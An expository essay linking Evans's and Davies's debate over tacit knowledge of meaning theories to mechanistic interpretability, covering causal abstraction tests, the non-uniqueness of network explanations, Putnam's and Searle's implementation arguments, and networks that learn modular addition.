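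According to a passage that Wright (1986) quotes in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, tacit knowledge of the compositional theory requires twenty of these states. Two of them help explain the speaker's response to any given sentence, and each is involved in her responses to ten sentences. Tacit knowledge of the list requires a hundred states, one for each sentence.

Evans did not think these states were beliefs. Wright explains why with the example of a rat that avoids a food because it was once ill after eating it. The rat's state leads only to avoiding the food, though we might casually say the rat believes the food is poisonous. A person who believes that a food is poisonous might avoid it, keep it away from her children, or eat a little more of it each day to build up resistance, depending on what else she believes and wants. The state behind the name a is more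 like the rat's, because its only use is to help the speaker understand sentences with a in them. In a passage quoted in *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), Evans describes such a state as "inferentially insulated" from the speaker's other thoughts.

### Learning, loss and revision

Since the two theories require different numbers of states, they make different predictions about what happens when a speaker gains, loses or changes one.

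| Change | If the speaker has the list | If she has a state for each word |
|---|---|---|
| She meets a new name, k, in one sentence, and learns that Fk means that Kate is bald | She understands one new sentence and has nine still to learn. | She understands all ten sentences with k in them. |
| An injury destroys one state | She loses one sentence and keeps 99. | She loses all ten sentences that contain one word and keeps 90. |
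| An injury destroys two states | She loses two sentences. | She loses 19 if the words are a name and a predicate, which share a sentence, and 20 otherwise. |
| She finds out that Fa is about Jack, not John | She changes her understanding of one sentence. | She changes her understanding of all ten sentences with a in them. |

The difference is even larger for someone learning the whole language. She needs a hundred lessons if she memorises the list, but might need only ten, such as Fa, Gb, Hc and so on, if she has a state for each word and can tell which part of each sentence is the name. A clever speaker who had memorised the list might notice the pattern and work out the other nine sentences with k. But she would be treating k as a unit with its own meaning, which is what the compositional theory describes.

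The loss of ten sentences is strong evidence only if they all share a word. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten sentences from a hundred, and all ten share a word in only twenty of them. If an injury removed ten entries from the list at random, the chance of losing such a set would be about one in 870 billion.

These are the kind of observations Quine wanted, since they concern what speakers do besides giving verdicts on sentences. Evans thought a satisfactory account of the speaker's brain would be decisive. Wright thinks he had this backwards, because we would choose between accounts of the brain by whether they fit the evidence about learning and loss. Wright also observes that the philosophers who built theories of meaning had mostly not used such evidence. They took their categories of words more or less from the logician Gottlob Frege and relied on their own sense of what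 English sentences mean. If Evans is right, this is an odd way to find out what states speakers have.

### Davies's mirror constraint

The philosopher Martin Davies turned Evans's idea into a general requirement in 1987. *Tacit Knowledge* (1997), a chapter by Alexander Miller, calls it the mirror constraint. It requires the causal structure behind a speaker's understanding to mirror the structure of the theory's derivations. If the derivations for two sentences use the same axiom, a single state should help to cause her understanding of both. In the compositional theory, the derivations for Fa and Gb together use everything needed for Fb and Ga, so a speaker who understands the first two sentences should be able to understand the other two without learning anything more. The four entries in the list have nothing in common, so the mirror constraint gives no reason to expect this there.

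The constraint can also separate theories that are much more alike. A third theory has no general rule for combining words and instead puts a rule for combining in each predicate's entry. The entry for F is that joining F to any name makes a sentence that is true if and only if the thing named is bald. This theory has 20 axioms instead of 21. It predicts the same results as the compositional theory when a speaker learns or loses a single word, but according to *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?*, Davies distinguished the two by what happens when a speaker revises an axiom. Suppose people start using all their sentences to talk about the past, so that Fa now means that John was bald. A speaker with the general rule could adjust to all hundred sentences by changing that one rule, while a speaker with the third theory would have to change ten entries, each covering ten sentences.

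This also bears on Wright's objection that Evans counted 20 states for 21 axioms. Evans's disposition for a name already includes combining it with predicates, so a separate state for the general rule would add nothing. Yet without that rule, the compositional theory implies nothing about any sentence. The third theory avoids the mismatch. If a speaker adjusted to the past tense all at once, we would have a reason to add a state for the rule.

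Davies saw that evidence from loss could mislead. He imagined a speaker who has the list, stored in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells. Each row holds the sentences for one name, each column holds those for one predicate, and the cells need nutrients that reach them along the rows and columns. If the supply to one row fails, the speaker loses all ten sentences with that name, as though she had lost a state for the name itself. Davies answered that the nutrient supply does not respond to the information in the cells. Correcting the entry for Fa would leave the other nine entries in its row unchanged, so revision would show that she has a list. Learning would show it too, since supplying nutrients to a new row would not fill its cells with meanings.

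*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* doubts that revision is enough, because somebody could probably invent a similar story for it. For example, the grid might have a device that copies any correction along the row, so that changing "John" to "Jack" in one cell changes it in all ten. Unlike the nutrient supply, this device would at least respond to what the cells contain. But the speaker would still understand each sentence by looking in its own cell, so the list would describe how she understands sentences, and the compositional theory would describe only how she revises that understanding. To detect this, someone would have to switch off the copying device and change one cell from outside, which is hardly possible with a person but is possible with a neural network.

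### Level 1.5

The list and the compositional theory give the same answers, so they agree at Marr's computational level, which concerns what the speaker computes. But they don't quite differ in algorithm either. Suppose two speakers both have a state for each word, but one works out whom a sentence is about before the predicate, and the other starts with the predicate. Their algorithms differ, and one might answer sooner if the sentence is interrupted halfway, but both use the same information about the same twenty words.

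Peacocke (1986), in *Explanation in Computational Psychology*, called the level of description that they share "level 1.5" because it lies between Marr's first and second levels. A description at this level specifies the information a system draws on to get its answers, but not the order of the steps or how the system stores the information. The speaker with the list draws on a fact about each sentence, while the other two draw on facts about words.

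Most of Evans's evidence is about what a speaker's understanding depends on. If a speaker loses ten sentences at once, we learn that the sentences depended on something in common, but not whether she used to look up the name first. So a logical description may correctly identify the premises a system relies on even if the system does not use them in the order we write them.

### Whether the speaker knows anything

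The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* points out that a cyclist's movements fit equations of physics that she need not know, and that a speaker might likewise fit the theory of her language without knowing it. Evans's evidence shows which sentences depend on a common state, which a correct description alone would not show, but that state is not necessarily knowledge.

Wright asks why we should prefer a theory whose axioms are about meaning. Someone who wants to explain the pattern of losses could instead keep the list and add that a single brain state is involved in understanding every sentence that contains *a*. This addition is about causes and does not mention what *a* refers to.

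*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* reports Miller's reply that a theory constrained to yield the meanings of sentences is a theory of meaning, whatever its axioms look like. More practically, the list with Wright's addition lets us predict that a speaker who learns Fk will understand nine more sentences, but not what she will take them to mean, because it has no entries for them yet. To predict that she will take Gk to mean that Kate is happy, we have to say what the new state contributes to each sentence, and the simplest way is to say that k refers to Kate. This gives us a reason to describe the state in terms of meaning, though not yet to call it knowledge.

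Davies accepted that tacit knowledge differs from ordinary knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three differences he identified: speakers are not conscious of what they tacitly know, they need not have the concepts a theorist uses to state it, and they cannot combine it with their other knowledge to draw conclusions. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* objects that a state with no connection to the speaker's reasons or concepts "isn't any form of knowledge", however well it predicts what she will learn or forget. Weiss (2004), in *Knowledge of Meaning*, argues instead that speakers do have genuine knowledge of what words mean, even if they can't state it.

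Much of this disagreement is about the word "knowledge", and Wright proposes to do without the word. Some pigeons can fly home from places they have never been. To understand how, we might write a program that takes what a pigeon can sense and works out which way it should fly, and then find out how the bird's body carries out something like that program. Nobody would conclude that the pigeon knows the program. Wright suggests treating theories of meaning the same way, without assuming that each axiom has its own state in the brain. But many programs could bring a pigeon home, just as two theories give the right meanings for a hundred sentences. *Tacit Knowledge* argues that Wright's proposal therefore presupposes something like Davies's mirror constraint.

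## A network trained on exclusive-or: testing a logical description against the inside

Unlike a speaker's brain, an artificial neural network is a program whose internal states are all numbers that researchers can read and overwrite. They can therefore test whether a logical description matches both the network's behaviour and its internal states.

A network for exclusive-or is small enough to follow in full. It takes two inputs, A and B, each of which is 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Here are two logical descriptions of this behaviour:

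- "Not both": (A or B) and not (A and B)
- "One alone": (A and not B) or (B and not A)

The descriptions agree on all four possible inputs, as Evans's two theories agree on all hundred sentences. In Marr's terms, they describe the same computation but different algorithms. A system that follows "not both" works out whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are. A system that follows "one alone" works out whether A is 1 without B and whether B is 1 without A.

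A neural network could work in either way. Each of its units multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights, adds them up and outputs a number that depends on the total. Suppose that this number is 1 if the total reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. An engineer could build "not both" by hand with two inner units that each add A and B. The first has a threshold of 1, so it computes "A or B", and the second has a threshold of 2, so it computes "A and B". The output unit then subtracts the second unit's output from the first's. She could build "one alone" with one inner unit that computes A − B and another that computes B − A, each with a threshold of 1, and an output unit that adds their outputs.

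A training program starts a network with random weights and adjusts them until the outputs are right. Because nobody chooses the weights, someone has to find out afterwards what the inner units stand for, if anything.

### Copying a state from one run to another

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method for testing whether a logical description matches a network's internal workings. The researcher writes her hypothesis as a simple model with named intermediate variables, matches each variable to a place in the network, and tests the match with interchange interventions. In an interchange intervention, she runs the network on two inputs, the base and the source, then repeats the base run with one internal state replaced by its value from the source run. If the match is correct, the network's output should change in the same way as the simple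 model's output does when she makes the corresponding replacement there.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that adds three numbers, perhaps by adding the first two and then the third. If the base is 1, 2, 3 and the source is 4, 5, 6, copying the state that carries the sum of the first two numbers replaces 3 with 9, so the output should be 9 + 3 = 12 instead of 6.

For exclusive-or, suppose the base is (1,1), the source is (1,0), and the researcher thinks that an inner unit carries "A and B". The network normally outputs 0 for the base. When she copies the unit's value from the source, "A and B" changes from 1 to 0 while "A or B" stays at 1, so the output should become 1. If the unit carries "B and not A" instead, the output should stay 0, because "B and not A" is 0 for both inputs.

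An output of 1 would not yet show that she was right, because a unit carrying "A and not B" would have the same effect. She can separate these possibilities by using the same source with (0,0) as the base:

| What the copied unit carries | Output with base (1,1) | Output with base (0,0) |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 0 |
| A and not B | 1 | 1 |
| B and not A | 0 | 0 |

A unit with no effect would also give two zeros. To distinguish it from a unit carrying "B and not A", she could copy the unit's value from (0,1) to (0,0). The output should change to 1 only if the unit carries "B and not A".

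A complete test covers every pair of inputs and every variable. If matching interventions on the simple model and the network always give matching outputs, the simple model is a causal abstraction of the network. For larger networks, researchers usually test a sample of pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of interventions where the outputs match. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) uses this share to measure how closely a simple model approximates a network.

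Interchange intervention improves on an older method, in which researchers train a small program called a probe to guess a variable from a network's internal states. As Geiger and colleagues point out, a probe can succeed even if the network doesn't use the information. In Quine's terms, a successful probe shows only that the variable fits the network's states, while an interchange intervention is meant to show that the variable guides the output.

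Geiger and colleagues also tried the method on language. They trained two networks to classify pairs of sentences by whether one follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither, using sentences with words such as "every" and "no". A network based on the language model BERT got 88% right on the hardest test, and interchange interventions showed that its inner states partly matched a logical model of the task. A simpler network got 46% right, and the interventions found no such match in it.

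### Counting the descriptions that pass

This kind of test would settle which description is true of a network if only one could pass. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tests whether only one can, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. The main example is a network that computes exclusive-or with two inner layers of three units each. The researchers trained it on zeros and ones with random noise added, then looked for explanations in two ways.

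One method started from circuits, which are parts of the network made up of some of its units and connections. The researchers tested whether each possible circuit still computed exclusive-or when the rest of the network was deleted, and 85 did so perfectly. They then tried to read each unit in these circuits as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", in a way that was consistent with the unit's values. They found 45,543 ways to do this, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

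There are so many because the units produce decimal numbers, and someone has to decide which count as 0 and which as 1. Suppose a unit's value is near 0 for the input (0,0), near 1 for (0,1) and (1,0), and near 2 for (1,1). If values above 0.5 count as 1, the unit computes "A or B", but if only values above 1.5 count as 1, it computes "A and B". Later units rule out some of these choices, but the number of possible combinations still multiplies from unit to unit.

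These 85 circuits are fairly weak evidence about how the whole network works. A circuit that can do the job alone may not be the one that does it when the rest of the network is present, and checking that a reading is consistent with a unit's values does not involve copying states between runs.

Their other search did use interchange interventions. They took two algorithms for exclusive-or and looked for groups of units, with rules for reading their values, that matched an algorithm's variables under every intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm, counting the same algorithm in different units as a separate match. Since both algorithms passed in the same network, passing cannot show that a network uses one rather than the other. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that agreement under interventions does not settle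 where in a network each variable is.

The problem got worse as the networks got larger. When Méloux and colleagues increased the number of units per layer from two to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the numbers, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits. All these networks are tiny compared with a language model. Méloux and colleagues accept that large models may behave differently, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear should show why.

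They also ask whether it matters that several incompatible matches pass. An engineer who only wants to control a network's output can use any of them, since each correctly predicts what her interventions will do. But if she wants to know whether the network computes "A and B" on the way to its answer, she can't tell from matches that disagree.

### Maps of unlimited complexity

In the exclusive-or examples, each variable belongs to particular units. Larger networks often spread a variable over many units, so researchers use an alignment map, which converts a layer's unit values into new coordinates and can convert them back without loss. They copy one coordinate from the source run into the base run, convert the result back into unit values and let the network continue.

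Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it. The proof also assumes a few conditions they consider reasonable, including that different inputs lead to different states in every layer, and that every layer has some state that leads to each possible output.

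Roughly, the proof works because copying a coordinate can create a mixture that no real input produces. The network's normal behaviour doesn't determine which unit values such a mixture should stand for, so an unrestricted map can assign whatever values give the desired result. For example, when we copy from (1,0) to (1,1), one map can translate the mixture into a state that leads to an output of 1, which is the correct result if the coordinate carries "A and B". Another map can translate it into a state that leads to 0, which is correct if the coordinate carries "B and not A".

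Sutter and colleagues then tested networks that could not do the task, a case the proof does not cover. They gave language models from the Pythia family sentences to complete, such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is Juana. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. With a complex map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% even in untrained models with random weights.

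An untrained model has no method for choosing the right name. Sutter and colleagues trained the map, which is also a neural network, to produce the outputs that the algorithm requires, so the map could learn the task even though the model had not. A high score with such a map is therefore no evidence that the model uses the algorithm.

### The rock and the wall

Philosophers had already argued about a similar problem with much simpler objects. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam claimed that every ordinary object implements every program of a certain simple kind. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) sets out the argument. The example is a rock between 12:00 and 12:07, and a program that alternates between two states, tick and tock. The rock's exact physical state never repeats, so we can use "tick" for all the states it passes through in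 the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes, and "tock" for all the others. The rock then alternates between tick and tock, as the program requires. The same method works for any program that takes no inputs.

In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle (1990) claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same structure as the program.

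Chalmers replied that a program also determines what would happen in circumstances that never arise. If the rock is in tick, it should go to tock however it came to be in tick. But if someone had warmed the rock at 12:03, it might have entered states that Putnam had not named. A program can also have rules for states that do not occur in a particular run, and nothing in the rock corresponds to these. Putnam had matched only a trace, the series of states in one run. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends the weaker claim that every open system implements the trace of a program over a limited time. Chalmers could accept this and still deny that the rock runs the program.

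However, Chalmers also showed that his first version of this requirement was too easy to meet. Any object with a reliable clock and a dial that stays where it is set can meet the requirement for every program without inputs. For programs with inputs, an object only needs to give the right outputs, have a dial and keep a record of its inputs. A device that always prints 0, with a dial and a record added, would then count as running a program that checks whether a number is prime and prints 0 either way.

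Similarly, suppose a device computes exclusive-or by recording its two inputs as one of four positions on a wheel and looking up the output in a table. We could label the position for (1,1) "A or B is true, and A and B is true", and label the others in the same way. The device would then satisfy the "not both" description for every possible input. With different labels, it would satisfy "one alone" just as well.

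To rule out such cases, Chalmers required the program's states to have parts. Each part must correspond to a separate region of the object, and the program's rules must hold for every combination of the parts' values. For "not both", it must be possible to set "A and B" to 0 while leaving "A or B" at 1. The wheel fails because it has only one part. An interchange intervention tests the same requirement in practice by combining part of one run with the rest of another.

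Chalmers also warned that this requirement would achieve nothing if an "arbitrary global mapping" of the whole object determined the value of each part, because the parts would no longer be independent. An unrestricted alignment map is this kind of mapping, applied to a layer of a network. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) makes this connection and describes the theorem of Sutter and colleagues as an even stronger argument than Putnam's or Searle's, because it holds despite the causal requirements that philosophers had expected to block those two. Requiring separate regions would block the new argument, but would also exclude networks that really spread a variable over many overlapping units. Chalmers suspected that the condition was too strict, since ordinary computers can move a stored value from one part of memory to another.

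Searle thought a better definition would not help, because nothing is a 0 or a 1 until someone treats it as one, whereas a thermostat is a thermostat because of its physical effects. Chalmers accepts that an object can satisfy several descriptions and that we choose which to use, but he argues that whether it satisfies a given description is an objective matter. The exclusive-or network partly supports Chalmers. Once a researcher has chosen a unit and a way of reading it, her claim about that unit is wrong if copying its value doesn't turn the output to 1, and she has no control over that result. But the network does not determine which ways of reading it she should allow.

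### Proposed remedies

The most common restriction is to allow only linear maps, in which each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the units' values. Sutter and colleagues found some support for this. During training, the score of linear maps in one Pythia model rose at roughly the same time as the model's ability to complete the sentences, while a complex map scored almost perfectly from the start. But they also cite growing evidence that networks store some information non-linearly, which a linear map would miss.

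*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can also find variables that a network doesn't use. In its imagined example, a language model correctly writes "the key is" and "the keys are". Someone adds a unit that records whether the subject of a sentence is masculine or feminine. The unit has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before. A linear map can still define a coordinate that combines this unit with whatever controls the verb. Copying the coordinate from a sentence about a woman into one about a man then changes "is" to "are", as though the model used plural verbs for women.

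*Parasite Features* reports a less obvious case in Llama 3.1, a real language model. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens, but for 18 and 11 they don't. A linear map gave a coordinate that seemed to represent this carry. If it did, copying its value from "18 and 11" to "27 and 64" should change the answer from 91 to 81. This kind of intervention worked well in the best layer. But removing the two directions that the map used reduced the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, about the same as removing two random directions. This suggests that the model does not rely on them, though other parts of a model can sometimes compensate for a missing one.

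*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) accepts that alignments are not unique and uses linear maps that cannot magnify differences. This restriction might exclude some of the false variables, since the main proof in *Parasite Features* depends on magnifying a difference between inputs until it changes the output. But *Parasite Features* also proves that, under stricter conditions, even rotations, which magnify nothing, can find false variables.

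Another remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation that passes. Some preference for simplicity seems unavoidable. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that a complete record of a network's calculations always trivially explains its output but is too long to be illuminating. But simplicity depends on what we count. "Not both" uses four logical operations and "one alone" uses five, but if we count "and not" as a single operation, each uses three. The two hand-built networks also have three units each. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity could not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that having one extra unit is a good reason to reject a completely different account.

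We could also prefer simpler maps, but then we need to decide how much accuracy to give up for simplicity. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide this, and note that researchers who used probes had the same argument and never settled it.

A third proposal is to test the map on inputs it was not trained on. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, it did badly. That is a good reason to distrust the map, since the algorithm is supposed to work for any names. But the same kind of map had done well on new sentences that used names from its training, even in untrained models, so the result depends on how different the new inputs are. The false carry variable also passed on additions that were not in its map's training data.

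Exclusive-or has only four inputs, so a researcher can hardly hold any back for testing, and she can vary nothing except the noise. A task with thousands of inputs, such as the modular addition that researchers have used to recover networks' algorithms, lets her hold most of them back.

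## Networks trained on modular addition: one task, several algorithms

To add two numbers modulo 113, we add them as usual and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more. For example, 50 + 80 is 130, which gives 17. Hours on a clock add modulo 12, so a three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1. There are 12,769 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 112, so a researcher can train a network on some of them and test it on all the others.

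"It adds modulo 113" exactly describes the behaviour of any network that gets every sum right, including one that has memorised all 12,769 answers. The description doesn't explain how such a network gets from 50 and 80 to 17.

### Turning numbers into angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, on 30% of the sums, then worked out how it computed the rest. The basic idea is to space the 113 numbers evenly around a circle, giving each number an angle. 50 is at about 159° and 80 is at about 255°. These angles add up to 414°, a full turn plus 54°, and 54° is the angle for 17. Dropping the full turn has the same effect as subtracting 113 from 50 + 80.

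The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine. If A and B are the angles of the two inputs, it combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

It then gives every possible answer c a score. If C is the angle of c, the score is cos(A + B − C), which reaches its maximum of 1 when C matches A + B. The network can calculate this from the two results above, because

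cos(A + B − C) = cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C

With only the circle just described, 17 would score 1 and 18 would score 0.998, so a tiny error could change the answer. The network instead uses five circles with the numbers in different orders. Each number is k/113 of a turn after the one before it, where k is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52, and the network adds up the five scores. Here are the scores of some possible answers to 50 + 80, rounded to two places:

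| Answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 33 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

On the first circle 25 does almost as well as 17, but on the second it is nearly opposite. Only 17 scores 1 on all five circles. Its closest rivals, 1 and 33, score about half as much in total. (The table counts the circles equally, whereas the real network can give some more weight than others.)

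### Removing and replacing parts

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by changing the network and recording its loss, the measure of error that training is designed to reduce. Removing any one of the five frequencies (the values of k) from the network's scores raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did not raise it. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%.

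They also replaced parts of the network with the formulas that were supposed to describe them. A wave-like formula with a single frequency closely matched 433 of the 512 units in the inner layer. Replacing those units' outputs with the formulas' values raised the loss by only 3% and did not affect accuracy. Ten directions in the same layer carried the cosine and sine of the sum at each of five frequencies. Keeping only those directions halved the loss, and removing them made the network do worse than giving every answer an equal chance.

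This is much better evidence than that for the carry variable in Llama 3.1, where removing the supposedly important directions made almost no difference. Nanda and colleagues also found the ten directions in the network's weights, so they did not rely on a map trained to pass the test.

They could also follow the procedure as it developed. After about 1,400 passes through the training data, the network had memorised the training sums but did badly on the others. Its accuracy then hardly changed until about pass 9,400. Over the same period, though, removing the five frequencies did more and more damage to its performance on the training sums, so it was coming to rely on the circles even for sums it had already memorised. Its performance on new sums then improved suddenly, as the memorised answers faded. Researchers call this late improvement grokking.

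Training included weight decay, which keeps pushing weights towards zero. The circles needed smaller weights than the memorised answers, so weight decay favoured the circles. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that this kind of explanation, in which two circuits compete and one is more efficient, also correctly predicted "ungrokking", where a network goes back to memorising.

In Evans's terms, the network began with something like the list of a hundred sentences and ended with something more like the compositional theory. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as a transition from rote memorisation to "principled understanding". The claim about memorisation is well supported. Whether the finished network has principled understanding depends on what we expect of understanding, since it still can't add modulo 114 or represent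 the number 113.

### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that a network can also use circles in a different way. They trained two kinds of transformer to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, the part of a transformer that sets how much each input contributes and can in effect multiply one input by another. The other had fixed attention, so every input always contributed equally. Both learned to add perfectly, and both arranged the numbers in circles. The network with ordinary attention used the procedure Nanda and colleagues found, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. The one with fixed attention used a procedure they call the Pizza.

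The Pizza algorithm is easiest to see on a clock face with twelve hours. To add 1 and 5, we mark both on the rim and find the point halfway between them, which lies towards 3 o'clock. The midpoint of 2 and 4 also lies towards 3 o'clock, but closer to the rim. The midpoint of 7 and 11, which add up to 18, or 6 on the clock, lies towards 9 o'clock. So every pair that adds up to 6 has its midpoint on the line from 3 to 9, and every other answer has its own line. The network only has to identify which line the midpoint is nearest to, or which slice of the pizza it is in.

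It can do this without multiplying the inputs. It averages the two positions and takes absolute values, which means ignoring minus signs, so that the two ends of a line count as the same. If the line is at an angle t, the angle of the answer is 2t, and the network can use the approximation

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

This is exact at 0°, 45° and 90°. At 30° it gives 0.37 instead of 0.5, which is close enough to be useful.

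The procedure has a weakness that the Clock does not. Since 6 and 12 are opposite each other on the clock face, their midpoint is the centre, which is on every line. The same is true of 1 and 7, although those two make 8 instead of 6. The scores on a single circle show the difference, with w standing for the angle between consecutive numbers:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

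The extra factor is close to zero when a and b are nearly opposite. On one circle in the Pizza network, numbers that are 26 apart are nearly opposite, and the factor is about 0.03. The network compensates by using several circles, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one are usually not opposite on the others. When Zhong and colleagues left it with a single circle, it got only 32.8% of the sums right and failed completely at certain distances between a and b. With a single circle, the Clock network's accuracy did not depend on that distance.

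They also developed two measurements for telling the procedures apart in complete networks. The first measures how similarly a score responds to small changes in the positions of a and b. In the Pizza, the two responses should be the same, because only the average of the positions matters. The similarity was 99% in the Pizza network and 33% in the Clock network. The second is close to 0 if the score of the correct answer depends mainly on the distance between a and b, and close to 1 if that distance is irrelevant. It was 0.17 for the Pizza network and 0.85 for the Clock network.

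The second measurement uses only the networks' outputs, so whether the two networks behave identically depends on what we record. They give the same answers with different scores, and someone who knew what to look for could tell them apart without examining their internals. Marr and Poggio had similarly distinguished two methods of matching images by how they failed.

Zhong and colleagues could change which of the two procedures a network learned by adjusting how much of the ordinary attention they kept, and the switch was fairly sharp. Some networks seemed to combine the two. Only about 34% of the one-layer transformers they trained arranged the numbers in nearly perfect circles. Others used lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later study. We therefore can't conclude from one well-understood network that transformers in general add like a clock.

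### The approximate Chinese remainder theorem

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the networks share a common strategy despite these differences. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. Suppose a number from 0 to 90 leaves 3 when divided by 7, and 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder limits it to 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on, and the second to 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists. This always works because 91 is 7 × 13 and the two factors have no common divisor greater than 1. We can therefore add modulo 91 by adding modulo 7 and modulo 13, then finding the one number from 0 to 90 that fits both results.

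A network that adds modulo 113 can't do exactly this, because 113 is prime, but it can use its circles to do something similar. On the circle with k = 14, the numbers closest to 17 are 9 and 25, followed by 1 and 33. On the circle with k = 35, they are 59 and 88, followed by 46 and 101. If one unit responds to 17 and its neighbours on the first circle, and another responds to 17 and its neighbours on the second, 17 is the only number that both respond to. McCracken and colleagues call such groups approximate cosets. The real groups are larger and have no sharp edges, which is one reason a network uses several circles.

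Their evidence comes from transformers and simpler networks with one to four layers. In the first layer, the units of all these networks closely matched simple waves in a and b, whether the network was of the Clock or the Pizza type. Later layers of the transformers also needed waves in a + b. The theory predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs will grow only with the logarithm of the modulus, and this was roughly what they found. When the modulus was 66, which has factors, the networks preferred frequencies that divide the numbers into exact groups. (They often learned just one such frequency, though, along with others that gave approximate groups.)

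McCracken and colleagues use Marr's levels to explain why earlier researchers had disagreed. Those researchers used "algorithm" to mean what a circuit does with a single frequency, and the Clock and the Pizza do different things with it. McCracken and colleagues use the word to mean the strategy of the whole network, which they think the Clock and the Pizza share. They place this strategy at Marr's computational level.

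Marr's computational level seems too high for the strategy that the Clock and Pizza networks share. A network with 12,769 memorised answers computes the same thing for the same reason, but it doesn't place numbers on circles. The shared strategy fits better at Peacocke's "level 1.5", which specifies what information a system draws on but not the steps it follows. Both networks draw on the positions of a and b on a few circles, but combine them differently. We can use the shared strategy to estimate how many frequencies to expect with a larger modulus, but to predict which sums will go wrong if only one circle is left, we need to know whether the network is a Clock or a Pizza.

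### A complete record of the calculation

The description "it adds modulo 113" leaves out the whole procedure, but a description can also include too much. Judging by its layer sizes, the network that Nanda and colleagues studied does more than a quarter of a million multiplications to get from 50 and 80 to 17. Writing them all down in order would give a proof, checkable line by line, that the network outputs 17, with no step missing or invented.

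Yet we could not see from the record that the network uses circles. We would see a great many decimal numbers, with nothing to indicate which ones matter or what they have in common. A record of the same kind for a training sum at pass 1,400, when the network was still relying on memory, would have the same length and the same sequence of operations. Reading the two records would not be enough to tell a memorised answer from a calculated one. The first record also covers only 50 + 80, so we would have to run the network again to find out what it does with 50 + 81.

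*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* treats it as strange that researchers can read every number in a neural network exactly and still not understand what it does, whereas physicists have to work with imperfect instruments. The paper links understanding to compression, because a good explanation uses regularities to describe briefly what would otherwise take a lot of data. It adds that brevity is not enough, since a compressed file is no easier to understand than the original.

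The account in terms of circles does well by this standard. The network gives 113 scores for each of its 12,769 sums, about 1.4 million in all. A formula with five frequencies, each with its own weight, accounts for 95% of the variation in these scores. The remaining 5% doesn't seem to help, because the loss was lower when Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's scores with the formula's. The formula's parts also correspond to states inside the network, so it describes more than the outputs. *A Mathematical Philosophy* counts an explanation as faithful only if there is such a match at each layer, and gives the work of Nanda and colleagues as an example.

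### Where a network's algorithm belongs

The complete record also poses a problem for applying Marr's levels to a trained network. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that, until somebody has interpreted the network, the only "algorithm" we can name is the whole calculation from input to output. Every network of the same design would then have the same description at the algorithmic level, whether it memorised the answers or used a Clock or a Pizza.

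The computational level is easier to specify, because people choose what to train a network to do. Ku and colleagues show that knowing the training task can help people predict some of even a large language model's behaviour without looking inside it. Such a model learns to predict text, so it should do better when the right answer is something people often write. When GPT-4 counted the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time if it was 29, which is less common in writing.

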